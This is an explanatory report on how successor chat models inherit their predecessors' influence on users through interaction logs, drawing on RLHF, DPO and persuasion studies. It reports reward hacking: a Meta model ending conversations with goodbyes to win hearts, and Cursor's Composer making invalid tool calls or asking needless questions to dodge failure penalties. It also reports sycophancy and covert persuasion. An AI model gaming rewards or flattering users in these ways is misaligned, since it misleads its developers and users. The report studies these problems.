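# How successor models inherit their predecessors' influence through deployment data

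## What are deployment data, and where does the earlier model leave its mark on them?

Deployment data are records of what users type to a released AI model, what the model answers and how the users react. Chatbot developers often train the next version of a model partly on these records, also known as interaction logs. The new version (the successor) then learns from conversations in which the old one (the predecessor) wrote the replies and may have influenced the users.

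Meta has published an unusually full account of one such chain. People can create AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and chat with them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind those characters, eight of which Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025. After each release, the team sampled live conversations, filtered them for privacy and safety, and had annotators judge possible responses. It also trained models to predict what users would do, such as whether someone would write back within ten minutes. The team used the annotators' judgements and some of these predictions to train the next version. In week-long trials on randomly assigned users, seven of the eight public versions raised engagement compared with the model then in service. The largest rise in how much active users engaged was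 19.4%.

So these models affect what their users do, at least in how much they chat. Suppose version 9 also changed what its users like, ask for or believe. Version 10 trains on conversations with those same users. Does it learn that change and pass it on, and if so, does the change weaken or grow? How much of it could Meta remove?

Meta had tried the method publicly some years before. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) introduced a research chatbot on a public website, with the stated aim of training later models on its conversations in successive large batches. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) then built its successor, BlenderBot 3x, using a log of more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of user feedback. Evaluators judged 94.4% of the new model's responses good, against 85.3% for its predecessor, and improvements like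 this give developers a reason to keep training on logs.

### Policies, logs and rewards

A chat model is a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability, written π(y | x), to each response y given a prompt x. The prompt is everything in the model's context, including any instructions and earlier turns of the conversation as well as the user's last message. The model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities.

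An interaction log is a list of triples (x, y, r), where x is the user's input, y is the model's response and r is the user's reaction. In BlenderBot 3's log, r was a thumbs up or a thumbs down with a reason, and users rated fewer than one in twenty of the bot's messages. Because such ratings are scarce, some developers infer the reaction from the user's next message. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a log this way, as a task, a logged response and the user turn that followed.

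The logging policy is the policy that produced the responses in a log, and a response's propensity is the probability that the logging policy gave it. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015), a paper on learning from the logs of search engines, advertising systems and similar systems, describes such data as "biased", because the responses the old system favoured appear too often, and "incomplete", because there is no feedback on the responses it could have given but didn't. The logging policy's support is the set of responses it had some chance of giving, and a log holds no direct evidence about responses outside that set.

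Developers rarely train on raw reactions alone. More often they fit a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the reason: nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a chatbot, but people can fairly easily pick the better of two answers. The usual reward model gives each response a score R(x, y), and training adjusts the scores until they match the choices that people made:

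P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two options have equal scores, people are equally likely to pick either one, and when one leads by two points, people should pick it about 88% of the time. Nie and colleagues use this form for annotators' choices and a closely related yes-or-no predictor for users' reactions.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference version of itself.

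Training is on-policy when the data come from the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from a different one. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for data from the current family of models. By the strict definition, training a successor on its predecessor's logged responses is always off-policy.

The reinforcement learning stage at Meta is a mixed case. The new model writes its own responses, so they are on-policy, but the prompts are logged conversations in which an earlier model wrote half the turns. The predecessor's text therefore remains in the training data.

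### Three places for a mark

With π₀ for the logging policy, the probability of finding a given triple in the log is

p₀(x, y, r) = p₀(x) × π₀(y | x) × p₀(r | x, y)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any log. The subscripts are the important part. The middle factor belongs to the predecessor by definition. The usual theory of learning from logs treats the outer two as unaffected by the predecessor. Swaminathan and Joachims, for example, assume that prompts come from a fixed, if unknown, distribution and that feedback depends only on the prompt and the response. These assumptions seem harmless for a week of search queries, but they are strong for a companion that someone talks to every evening for a year. There are reasons to think the predecessor can influence all three factors.

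A model influences which prompts it receives by affecting who comes back. Meta's other engagement measure, breadth, is the average share of users who engaged at all in a given period, and the best version raised it by 8.8%. That version's log therefore contains people, or visits, that the previous version's log would have lacked. The mix of users then affects the rest of the data. About 30% of the people who talked to BlenderBot 3 tried to provoke it or sent it toxic messages, and in those conversations users liked 1.5% of the bot's messages, compared with 2.6% in ordinary conversations.

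The predecessor also writes part of each prompt directly, and its successor can pick up habits from that text. In a small test, Nie and colleagues tried to reduce emoji use by stripping emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to models' strong tendency to imitate the style of earlier turns, since the logged conversations were full of emojis. Any other habit that appears in the text could presumably spread the same way.

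The second mark is on users' responses, because users can react only to what they were shown. Production language systems tend to show only the most likely output, to avoid giving customers inferior text (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*). Users therefore never react to the second most likely output, which some of them might have preferred.

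Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot for comments on a draft, and it praises 900 of the drafts and criticises 100. Users are indifferent between praise and criticism and like half of each, so the log holds 450 liked responses that praise and 50 that criticise. A successor that imitates the liked responses will praise 90% of the time, as its predecessor did, even though users had no preference for praise.

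The third mark is on the judgements. A person reacts differently to the same prompt and response because of what the predecessor did to them. Someone used to warm praise may find a measured answer cold. Such a change in what users want or approve of is called preference drift. Suppose that in the example a year of praise has changed people's tastes, so that they now like 60% of the praising responses and 40% of the critical ones. The log then holds 540 liked praising responses and 40 liked critical ones, and the imitating successor praises 93% of the time. The standard statistical repair, inverse propensity weighting (counting each logged example in proportion to one divided by its propensity), corrects for the over-supply of praise but not for the altered tastes.

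Research on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show people, offers a partial precedent for the third mark. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), reports that users trust the top of a recommended list and may overrate the items there, so the same item can be judged differently depending on how the system presents it. That effect is momentary, though, and much weaker than a lasting change of taste. Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, a newsletter post written when ChatGPT was new, describes a lasting effect it calls "second-order feedback", in which a system that repeatedly prompts a user may end up changing how the user behaves elsewhere. The post adds that machine learning systems did not yet work this way, but that there was no apparent structural reason why they could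 not.

It also matters whose judgement enters the training. Meta relied mainly on annotators' choices and used users' reactions as a supplement, partly because the reactions were noisy. An annotator who has never chatted with the predecessor cannot have been changed by using it, but annotators and users judge differently. When Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers re-rate BlenderBot 3's messages, the crowdworkers approved of 89.7% of the messages that users had liked, but also of 38.4% of those that users had flagged as off topic. Some of that gap is surely due to carelessness or mischief by users, and some may be due to taste or context that an outsider lacks, but a log alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

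Not every bias in the judgements comes from the predecessor, either. Nie and colleagues found that users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the model is thanking them and wishing them good night, so a model trained to predict these ratings learns to favour flattery. They connect this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT, which led it to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. People liked flattery long before chatbots existed, so the third mark includes only what the predecessor added to that taste.

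### Inherited influence as a comparison

Isolating the predecessor's contribution requires comparing the deployment data with the data that would have been collected without the predecessor. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary for this kind of comparison. A treatment has one potential outcome for each value it could take. Only the outcome for the value it actually took can be observed, and the others are counterfactual.

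Here the treatment is the release of the predecessor. Choose something about users to measure, say the share who consult a chatbot before a big decision. Let E₁(1) be the successor's effect on that share in the actual world. Let E₁(0) be the effect of the successor that the developer would have built had the predecessor never been deployed. Inherited influence is the difference:

I = E₁(1) − E₁(0)

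Let E₀ be the predecessor's own effect on the same measure. If I lies between zero and E₀, the successor has carried some or all of the influence forward. If I has the same sign as E₀ and is larger in magnitude, the successor has amplified the influence. Suppose the predecessor raised the share by 10 percentage points, the successor raises it by 12, and a successor built without the predecessor would have raised it by 5. The inherited part is then only 7 points, so the influence has shrunk. For amplification, the successor would have to raise the share by more than 15 points.

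Inherited influence, I, can also have the opposite sign to E₀. Version 12 of Meta's model used far too many emojis and engagement suffered, so the team changed its annotation guidelines and its data for versions 13 to 15. A developer who corrects a fault this way can overcorrect. Inherited influence isn't bad by definition, either. If BlenderBot 3x served people better because its makers had its predecessor's logs, that benefit is also inherited influence.

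The definition also covers influence that reaches the successor outside the logs. For instance, users can post their chats on the web, and the developer may later gather that text for training. The right comparison for isolating the effect of the logs is a world in which the developer released the predecessor but discarded the logs. The alternative successor would then learn from reference data, meaning training data whose content does not depend on previously deployed models.

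Ordinary product testing does not make either comparison. Meta's trials compared each new version with the one in service, and after the first release both had public predecessors. One of its experiments comes closer. The team trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from older versions' traffic. Users given the first engaged 10.6% more on the depth measure and 1.6% more on breadth. The choice of which predecessor's log to train on therefore affected users' engagement by a margin that a company would care about. The experiment does not isolate inherited influence, because both models were trained using logs, the two sets of prompts also differed in age, and engagement is a crude measure of what people want or believe. Still, the result gives developers a reason to prefer the most recent logs, which the immediate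 predecessor shaped.

Influence on users is also different from resemblance between models. When Nie and colleagues write that models can "inherit and amplify biases" from conversation history, they mean that the new model's text shows the same traits as the old model's, but more strongly. This can happen without any change in what users want. Two models can also resemble each other because they started from the same base model, even if neither learned from the other's logs. Influence on users can also carry over without resemblance. If a predecessor taught people to ask a chatbot to draft every difficult message, a successor could learn from the log that people come for this and continue the dependence, even while writing in an entirely different voice.

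### Two meanings of exposure bias

The distortion in the middle factor has a name, exposure bias, and unfortunately a second problem in language modelling has the same one.

In research on recommender systems, exposure bias arises because users can react only to what the system showed them. Chen and colleagues stress that this makes a missing click ambiguous, since a user who never clicked on a film may dislike it or may never have seen it. They note that some researchers call one form of this "previous model bias", because the earlier recommender decided what people saw. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) adds a less obvious form, in which the alternatives shown beside an item make it look worse or better than it is. Throughout this report, "exposure bias" in deployment data has this recommender-systems meaning.

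The other sense comes from text generation. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, observed that a language model learns to predict the next word after correct human text, but in use has to continue its own text, mistakes included. They argued that errors would build up as a result. Others have questioned how serious this is. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports an experiment in which a model continued openings of scrambled or random words, and its text did not get steadily worse as the theory predicted. This problem is nearly the opposite of the recommender one, because the training data contain too little of the model's own output rather than too much of its predecessor's.

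Recommender researchers encountered the retraining loop well before chatbot developers did. *DPR* (2023) states the premise that the old system's way of choosing what to show leaves its trace in the feedback and is "inherited by the new model". Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated small communities of users and compared recommenders that trained once with recommenders that retrained at every step on the behaviour they had helped to produce. Users' behaviour became more alike, and more so with more rounds of the loop. The simulated users had fixed tastes, so this happened without preference drift. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) proves that, without correction, systems that suggest connections in a network give a steadily rising share of recommendations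 to already favoured candidates.

Those findings only partly apply to chatbots, because a recommender picks from a catalogue while a chat model composes its answers. A recommender's operator can list every item that a user did not see and, accepting some worse recommendations, show a few at random. Kreutzer and colleagues calculate that a machine translation system with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 30,000 to the power of 100 possible outputs of 100 tokens, and the user reacts to only one of them.

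## How do developers train new models on the logs of earlier ones?

Developers use logs in four main ways. They can take only the prompts and have the new model write fresh responses. They can train it to imitate the logged responses, usually after filtering out bad ones. They can turn users' corrections into pairs of worse and better responses. They can also convert users' reactions into a numerical reward. Published systems often combine several of these methods, and each method passes on a different mix of the predecessor's influence on prompts, responses and judgements.

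### Prompts, and text to imitate

Using only the prompts from the logs seems to carry over the least of the predecessor's influence. If the new model writes its own responses and annotators judge them, the predecessor's responses are not used, and users whose tastes it changed do not affect which responses are rewarded. The predecessor's influence on the prompts remains, because the developer still trains on whatever its users came to ask.

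Removing the predecessor's text from those prompts doesn't remove all of its influence, because the users' messages still respond to it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They did not want to train it on ChatGPT's outputs, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new replies. But a user who wrote "make it shorter" was complaining about ChatGPT's long answer, and the complaint stays in the data even if Llama's replacement is already short. The problem grows as conversations go on. After the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages were new attempts at an earlier request that included some feedback on the reply.

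Supervised fine-tuning trains a new model to imitate logged responses by raising the probability of each token. When developers use users' ratings to decide which responses to keep, the predecessor influences the training data in three ways. It attracted the prompts, wrote the responses, and may have altered the tastes of the users who rated them. If annotators choose the responses instead, the influence through users' tastes mostly disappears, but the influence on prompts and responses remains.

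Developers with a strong new model have another reason not to train it to imitate an old one, since the old model's answers may be worse than its own. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on ChatGPT's replies from WildChat conversations in which users had given feedback. Its score fell from 81.9 to 73.2 on an instruction-following test and from 58.1 to 51.2 on a knowledge test. Some of the replies came from the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Imitating a well-filtered log of a good model would surely go better, but if users often objected to the old answers, their objections may be more useful for training than the answers themselves.

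### Learning from what users write next

Follow-up messages contain far more requests for changes than praise. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat and found that 26.51% were renewed attempts with feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied different criteria to an earlier release of the same collection and found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of multi-turn conversations, with dissatisfied outnumbering satisfied by about five to two.

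Shi and colleagues turned the complaints into training data as follows. The conversation up to the offending response becomes the prompt, and in the largest version of their dataset that response becomes the rejected example. GPT-4 summarises what the user seems to have wanted and writes a preferred response to match. This produced 20,281 pairs. Jin and colleagues used a similar recipe, in which a model rewrites the response in the light of the feedback. They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, DPO adjusts the model π to increase

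log σ( β [ log π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how sharply the training responds to each pair. The expression has the same form as the reward model described earlier, but a response's score is now β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under π_ref.

A pair of this kind pushes the successor away from its predecessor's behavior only where users complained. Users who dislike flattery may object to it and so help reduce it in the next model, but users who have learned to enjoy it will not object, and may instead complain when it is missing. Preference drift therefore reaches the successor by changing which complaints people make. The predecessor's influence on the responses themselves also reaches the successor, because people can correct only what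 they saw.

Jin and colleagues see an advantage in such data reflecting "preferences that adapt over time". Their method also summarises each user's history into a "persona" and trains the model to satisfy it. In a sample of 5,000 users, 84.5% seemed to prefer serious, formal responses and 4.9% casual ones. These users had formed or expressed their preferences while using ChatGPT, and a summary of their chats cannot separate the preferences they already had from any they acquired there.

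Kleine Buening and colleagues do without pairs altogether. Their method, a form of self-distillation, has the model read a logged response twice, once with only the conversation before it and once with the user's next message added. Each token in the response then gets a score:

A = log P(token | conversation, user's next message) − log P(token | conversation)

In one example, a user demands a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet" and protests. Given the protest, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability. If a word's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1, its score is about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely in future answers, even without a protest. After training on about 14,000 conversations, the Qwen3-8B model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general responses, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its other benchmark scores also rose slightly.

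The logged responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so this training was off-policy. An unbiased correction would have required the probabilities those models gave to their own tokens. The public logs do not contain them, so the team accepted a biased approximation. A developer training on logs from its own earlier model could have saved these probabilities.

In another experiment, the same team simulated a user whose preferences flipped after 250 interactions, for instance from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model soon reversed what it had learned. This is a strength if people change their minds for their own reasons, but a successor trained this way will also adapt to preferences that its predecessor shaped.

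*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) estimates how much of this feedback should change a model's behaviour towards everybody. A model classified 47.9% of the corrections in a set of real conversations as ones that should apply to all future users with the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with most of its classifications. Much of the rest was personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. Li and colleagues propose sorting the parts of each message before training. A correction that any valid answer must satisfy changes the model's default behaviour, while an optional refinement goes to a separate component that applies it only where it seems relevant. They leave anything ambiguous or unrelated out of the training targets.

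This kind of sorting might limit some preference drift. A request for a warmer tone would usually count as an optional refinement, so it would not change the answers everyone gets. Sorting would protect less against changed beliefs. If an earlier model convinced people of something false, they may "correct" the next model in good faith, and the correction will look like one that applies to everyone.

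Developers also screen feedback with AI judges, but these judges can overlook successful repairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to revise faulty responses with and without the user's feedback. In real conversations, feedback raised the rate of successful repairs from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. These figures are rough because human reviewers often disagreed with the automated check on whether a fault had been fixed. But in a cleaner test, with errors the researchers had planted, the judge still failed to pick the large model's repaired version 45% of the time.

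Jin and colleagues discard any rewrite that their reward model scores below the original. Such a filter could remove corrections that only the user could make and keep those that an existing model already rates as improvements. If the reward model is itself one of the developer's earlier models, the filter would pass that model's preferences to the successor, largely independently of users.

### Hearts as a reward

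Meta has tried a more direct use of users' approval on Meta AI, its general-purpose assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict "love reactions", the heart emojis users can add to a reply. Users gave hearts to about one reply in a thousand. The team chose hearts over thumbs up partly because new users who gave hearts were slightly more likely to still be active in the second week. This correlation may not be causal, since people who like a product are more likely both to send it hearts and to come back.

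The reward model learned from a million logged replies, a tenth of which had received hearts. The average score it gave each of ten earlier candidate models on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with that model's heart rate in live tests. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. All three also received rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), based on annotators' judgements. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

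| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received, relative to baseline | Helpfulness score, relative to baseline | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The larger gain is small in absolute terms, from about 1 heart per thousand replies to 1.28, and the smaller gain is barely distinguishable from chance. The change in manner was easier to see, as replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the two heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a model's effect on people would also be most worrying.

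The goodbyes were a case of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it answered one user's repeated gibberish with repeated farewells. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often leave a heart as they go. Earlier models had presumably said goodbye mostly when the user was leaving, so the log contained too few badly timed farewells for the reward model to learn that people dislike them. If so, gaps in what the earlier models had said caused a fault in their successor that they did not have themselves.

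Turning users' reactions into reward passes on all three marks of earlier models. The prompts came from live traffic, the reward model was trained only on responses that earlier models had shown people, and users supplied the judgements. Han and colleagues fairly object that annotators' tastes may differ from those of real users, but replacing annotators' judgements with users' reactions removes the protection against preference drift that outsiders provide. OpenAI partly did this with thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update it withdrew. Meta's experiment kept some of that protection through its helpfulness and safety rewards.

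### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, runs this loop at much higher speed. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how it trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a computer fairly faithfully, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate, so Cursor uses its real customers:

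1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users, and the editor records how they respond to its work.
2. The team gathers billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training update adjusts all of the model's weights according to the rewards.
4. The team runs the updated model through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to catch serious regressions.
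5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. This keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, because users have just been reacting to the same model that is being trained. Jackson and colleagues argue that off-policy data would make learning harder, when the reward is already so noisy that even on-policy training needs large batches. They add that it would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

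In tests on Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes during training. It often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty for failing. Cursor now counts invalid calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty on a risky task by asking a clarifying question instead of writing code. Editing rates would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

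Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the users are real than when they are simulated, and that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". That seems right for faults that stop people getting their work done, but a gradual change in the users themselves might never look like a fault.

On-policy training replaces the older model's policy in the middle factor of the log formula with the current model's. This removes the mismatch between the model that produced the data and the one that learns from them. It doesn't change the factors on either side, which describe what people ask and how they react. Someone who reacts to this afternoon's checkpoint may have used Composer for months, so earlier versions may have influenced their reaction.

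If a programmer stops reading a coding model's edits closely during the months when the logs are collected, more of the edits will stay in her code. The measure of success will then rise, and training will favour edits that look acceptable at a glance. This can happen even though all of the data are on-policy, meaning that they come from the model being trained. A randomised test of two checkpoints may not reveal the problem either, because both groups will include people who no longer read the edits closely.

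Composer's users typically respond to a suggested edit within an hour, so the reward for an edit cannot reflect how months of such edits affect the user. Cursor expects feedback to become slower but clearer as the model takes on longer tasks, because users will then be judging finished work. Cursor is also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, whose programmers would then be training the same model that was shaping their habits.

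### What the companies disclose

Cursor and researchers at Meta voluntarily published these details. Most of the current evidence about the largest chatbots comes from their terms of use and from the summaries of training content that the EU's AI Act requires.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT is trained further on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI excludes temporary chats and, by default, data from business customers and developers who use its API. However, if someone who has opted out rates a response, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Rated conversations are therefore overrepresented in the data available for training.

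OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company did not train the model on interactions with the model itself, but did use interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in the EU the day after the summary's date, so it probably learned from people who were using its predecessors. OpenAI also trained it on synthetic data written by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so those models also influenced their successor without going through users.

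In 2025, Anthropic began asking consumer users whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company keeps data for five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they do not. The policy does not cover business and API customers. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. With five years of logs, a successor could learn from several generations of predecessors at once. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, reports that the company used both chats and coding sessions. It adds that Anthropic may use data from employees' work with internal-only models, so some of the predecessors may never have been available to the public.

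Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, confirms that Google trains AI models on chats with its Gemini apps. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) confirms that Meta trains AI models on interactions with its Muse Spark model. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) had already announced that people's questions to Meta AI in the EU would help train its models.

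Outsiders can't work out how much the logs matter from any of these companies' terms or summaries. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies use the summary template to state whether they trained on user data, in which modalities and from which services. The form has no question about quantity. OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, but neither gives a figure for the part that came from users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* groups material from users with material from paid trainers and researchers. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an independent assessment, gives the summaries for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark a C+ or a C for transparency. A few smaller developers earned an A or better, so fuller disclosure is possible.

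To judge how much the logs influence a new model, we would need to know their weight in training as well as their share of the data. Users gave hearts to a thousandth of Meta AI's replies, and giving those hearts a modest weight in the reward changed the assistant's tone. A much larger volume of chats, mixed into trillions of tokens of web text, might change very little. The companies also do not explain in their current terms and summaries how they use the logs. Google's statement about Gemini chats would be true whether Google used only the prompts or rewarded the model for every sign of approval.

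## Do models change their users, and does the change reach the next model?

Preference drift can reach a successor only if the predecessor changes its users, the change lasts until they produce the training logs, and training on those logs changes how the successor behaves. The change in users need not last long, given how quickly Meta and Cursor released new versions, and continued use may renew an effect that would otherwise fade. Researchers have mostly studied the effects on users and on successors separately, and they have much better evidence that models change people than that those changes affect the next model.

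### How long does persuasion last?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports persuasion trials with an unusually long follow-up. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. On average, the AI models were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

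The team contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 answered. Among them, the AI conversations had originally raised agreement by 12.9 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, but only 1.9 points of that increase remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, an AI model persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity, but around four and a half months later the team detected no effect on a new donation decision.

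*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the same proportion remained after each further month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found 14%. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small remainder fades slowly. If so, a developer who trains on last month's logs would pick up much more of the effect than one who trains on last year's.

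Some effects persist better, at least in the short term. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a trial with 400 people, a reflective conversation with an AI moderately raised participants' intellectual humility, and the gain was the same size two weeks later. Longer follow-ups are scarce. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations that participants held over four weeks, was created partly because studies in the field usually measure attitudes immediately after a single exchange.

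### Persuasion in ordinary use

All of those participants had agreed to discuss a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot, paid registered voters in three US states to use it, and after four weeks randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

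The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to changes of roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The effect of the hidden persuasion was barely statistically significant on the full set of questions and not significant on the $1,500 question alone. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that it was growing over time.

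One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the team had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The hidden arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

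Fading may also have played a part. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had an opening for the subject in the last day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the last week. These groups depend on what people chose to talk about, so the pattern is only suggestive. Velez and colleagues found firmer evidence in a side experiment, in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to praise it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that shift remained three weeks later.

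Users in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it after the study, although they had sent about as many messages as everyone else during it. If people abandon a chatbot that tries to persuade them, they stop adding to its logs, which would limit what its successor could learn from them.

Another obstacle to passing on political opinions to a successor is that people seldom express them to a chatbot. On this platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and economic problems in 1.8%. Even a permanent change of mind about immigration would therefore leave few traces for a successor to learn from, while a new taste for warm or flattering answers could affect a user's reactions in almost any conversation. The most careful experiments have measured changes in political opinion, which would show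 up least in the logs.

There is less evidence about whether models change users' tastes. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in Science in 2026. Flattering AI responses made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others, and made them trust and prefer the AI more. This is close to preference drift, but showing drift would require measuring whether using such a model makes people want more flattery than they did before.

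### Writing and judgement

Writing assistants can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, which shifted both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards. A later study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found that biased autocomplete suggestions caused a similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift.

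These surveys followed the writing task, so they are evidence of an immediate effect. But an assistant's influence on the text can reach a successor even if the writer's opinion soon reverts. In a randomised trial reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by people who relied heavily on a language model clustered in meaning, away from essays that people wrote alone. Essays by people who only asked the model for advice stayed closer to the unaided ones. If someone pastes a heavily assisted essay into a chatbot and asks for comments, the earlier model's prose enters the log as the user's own words.

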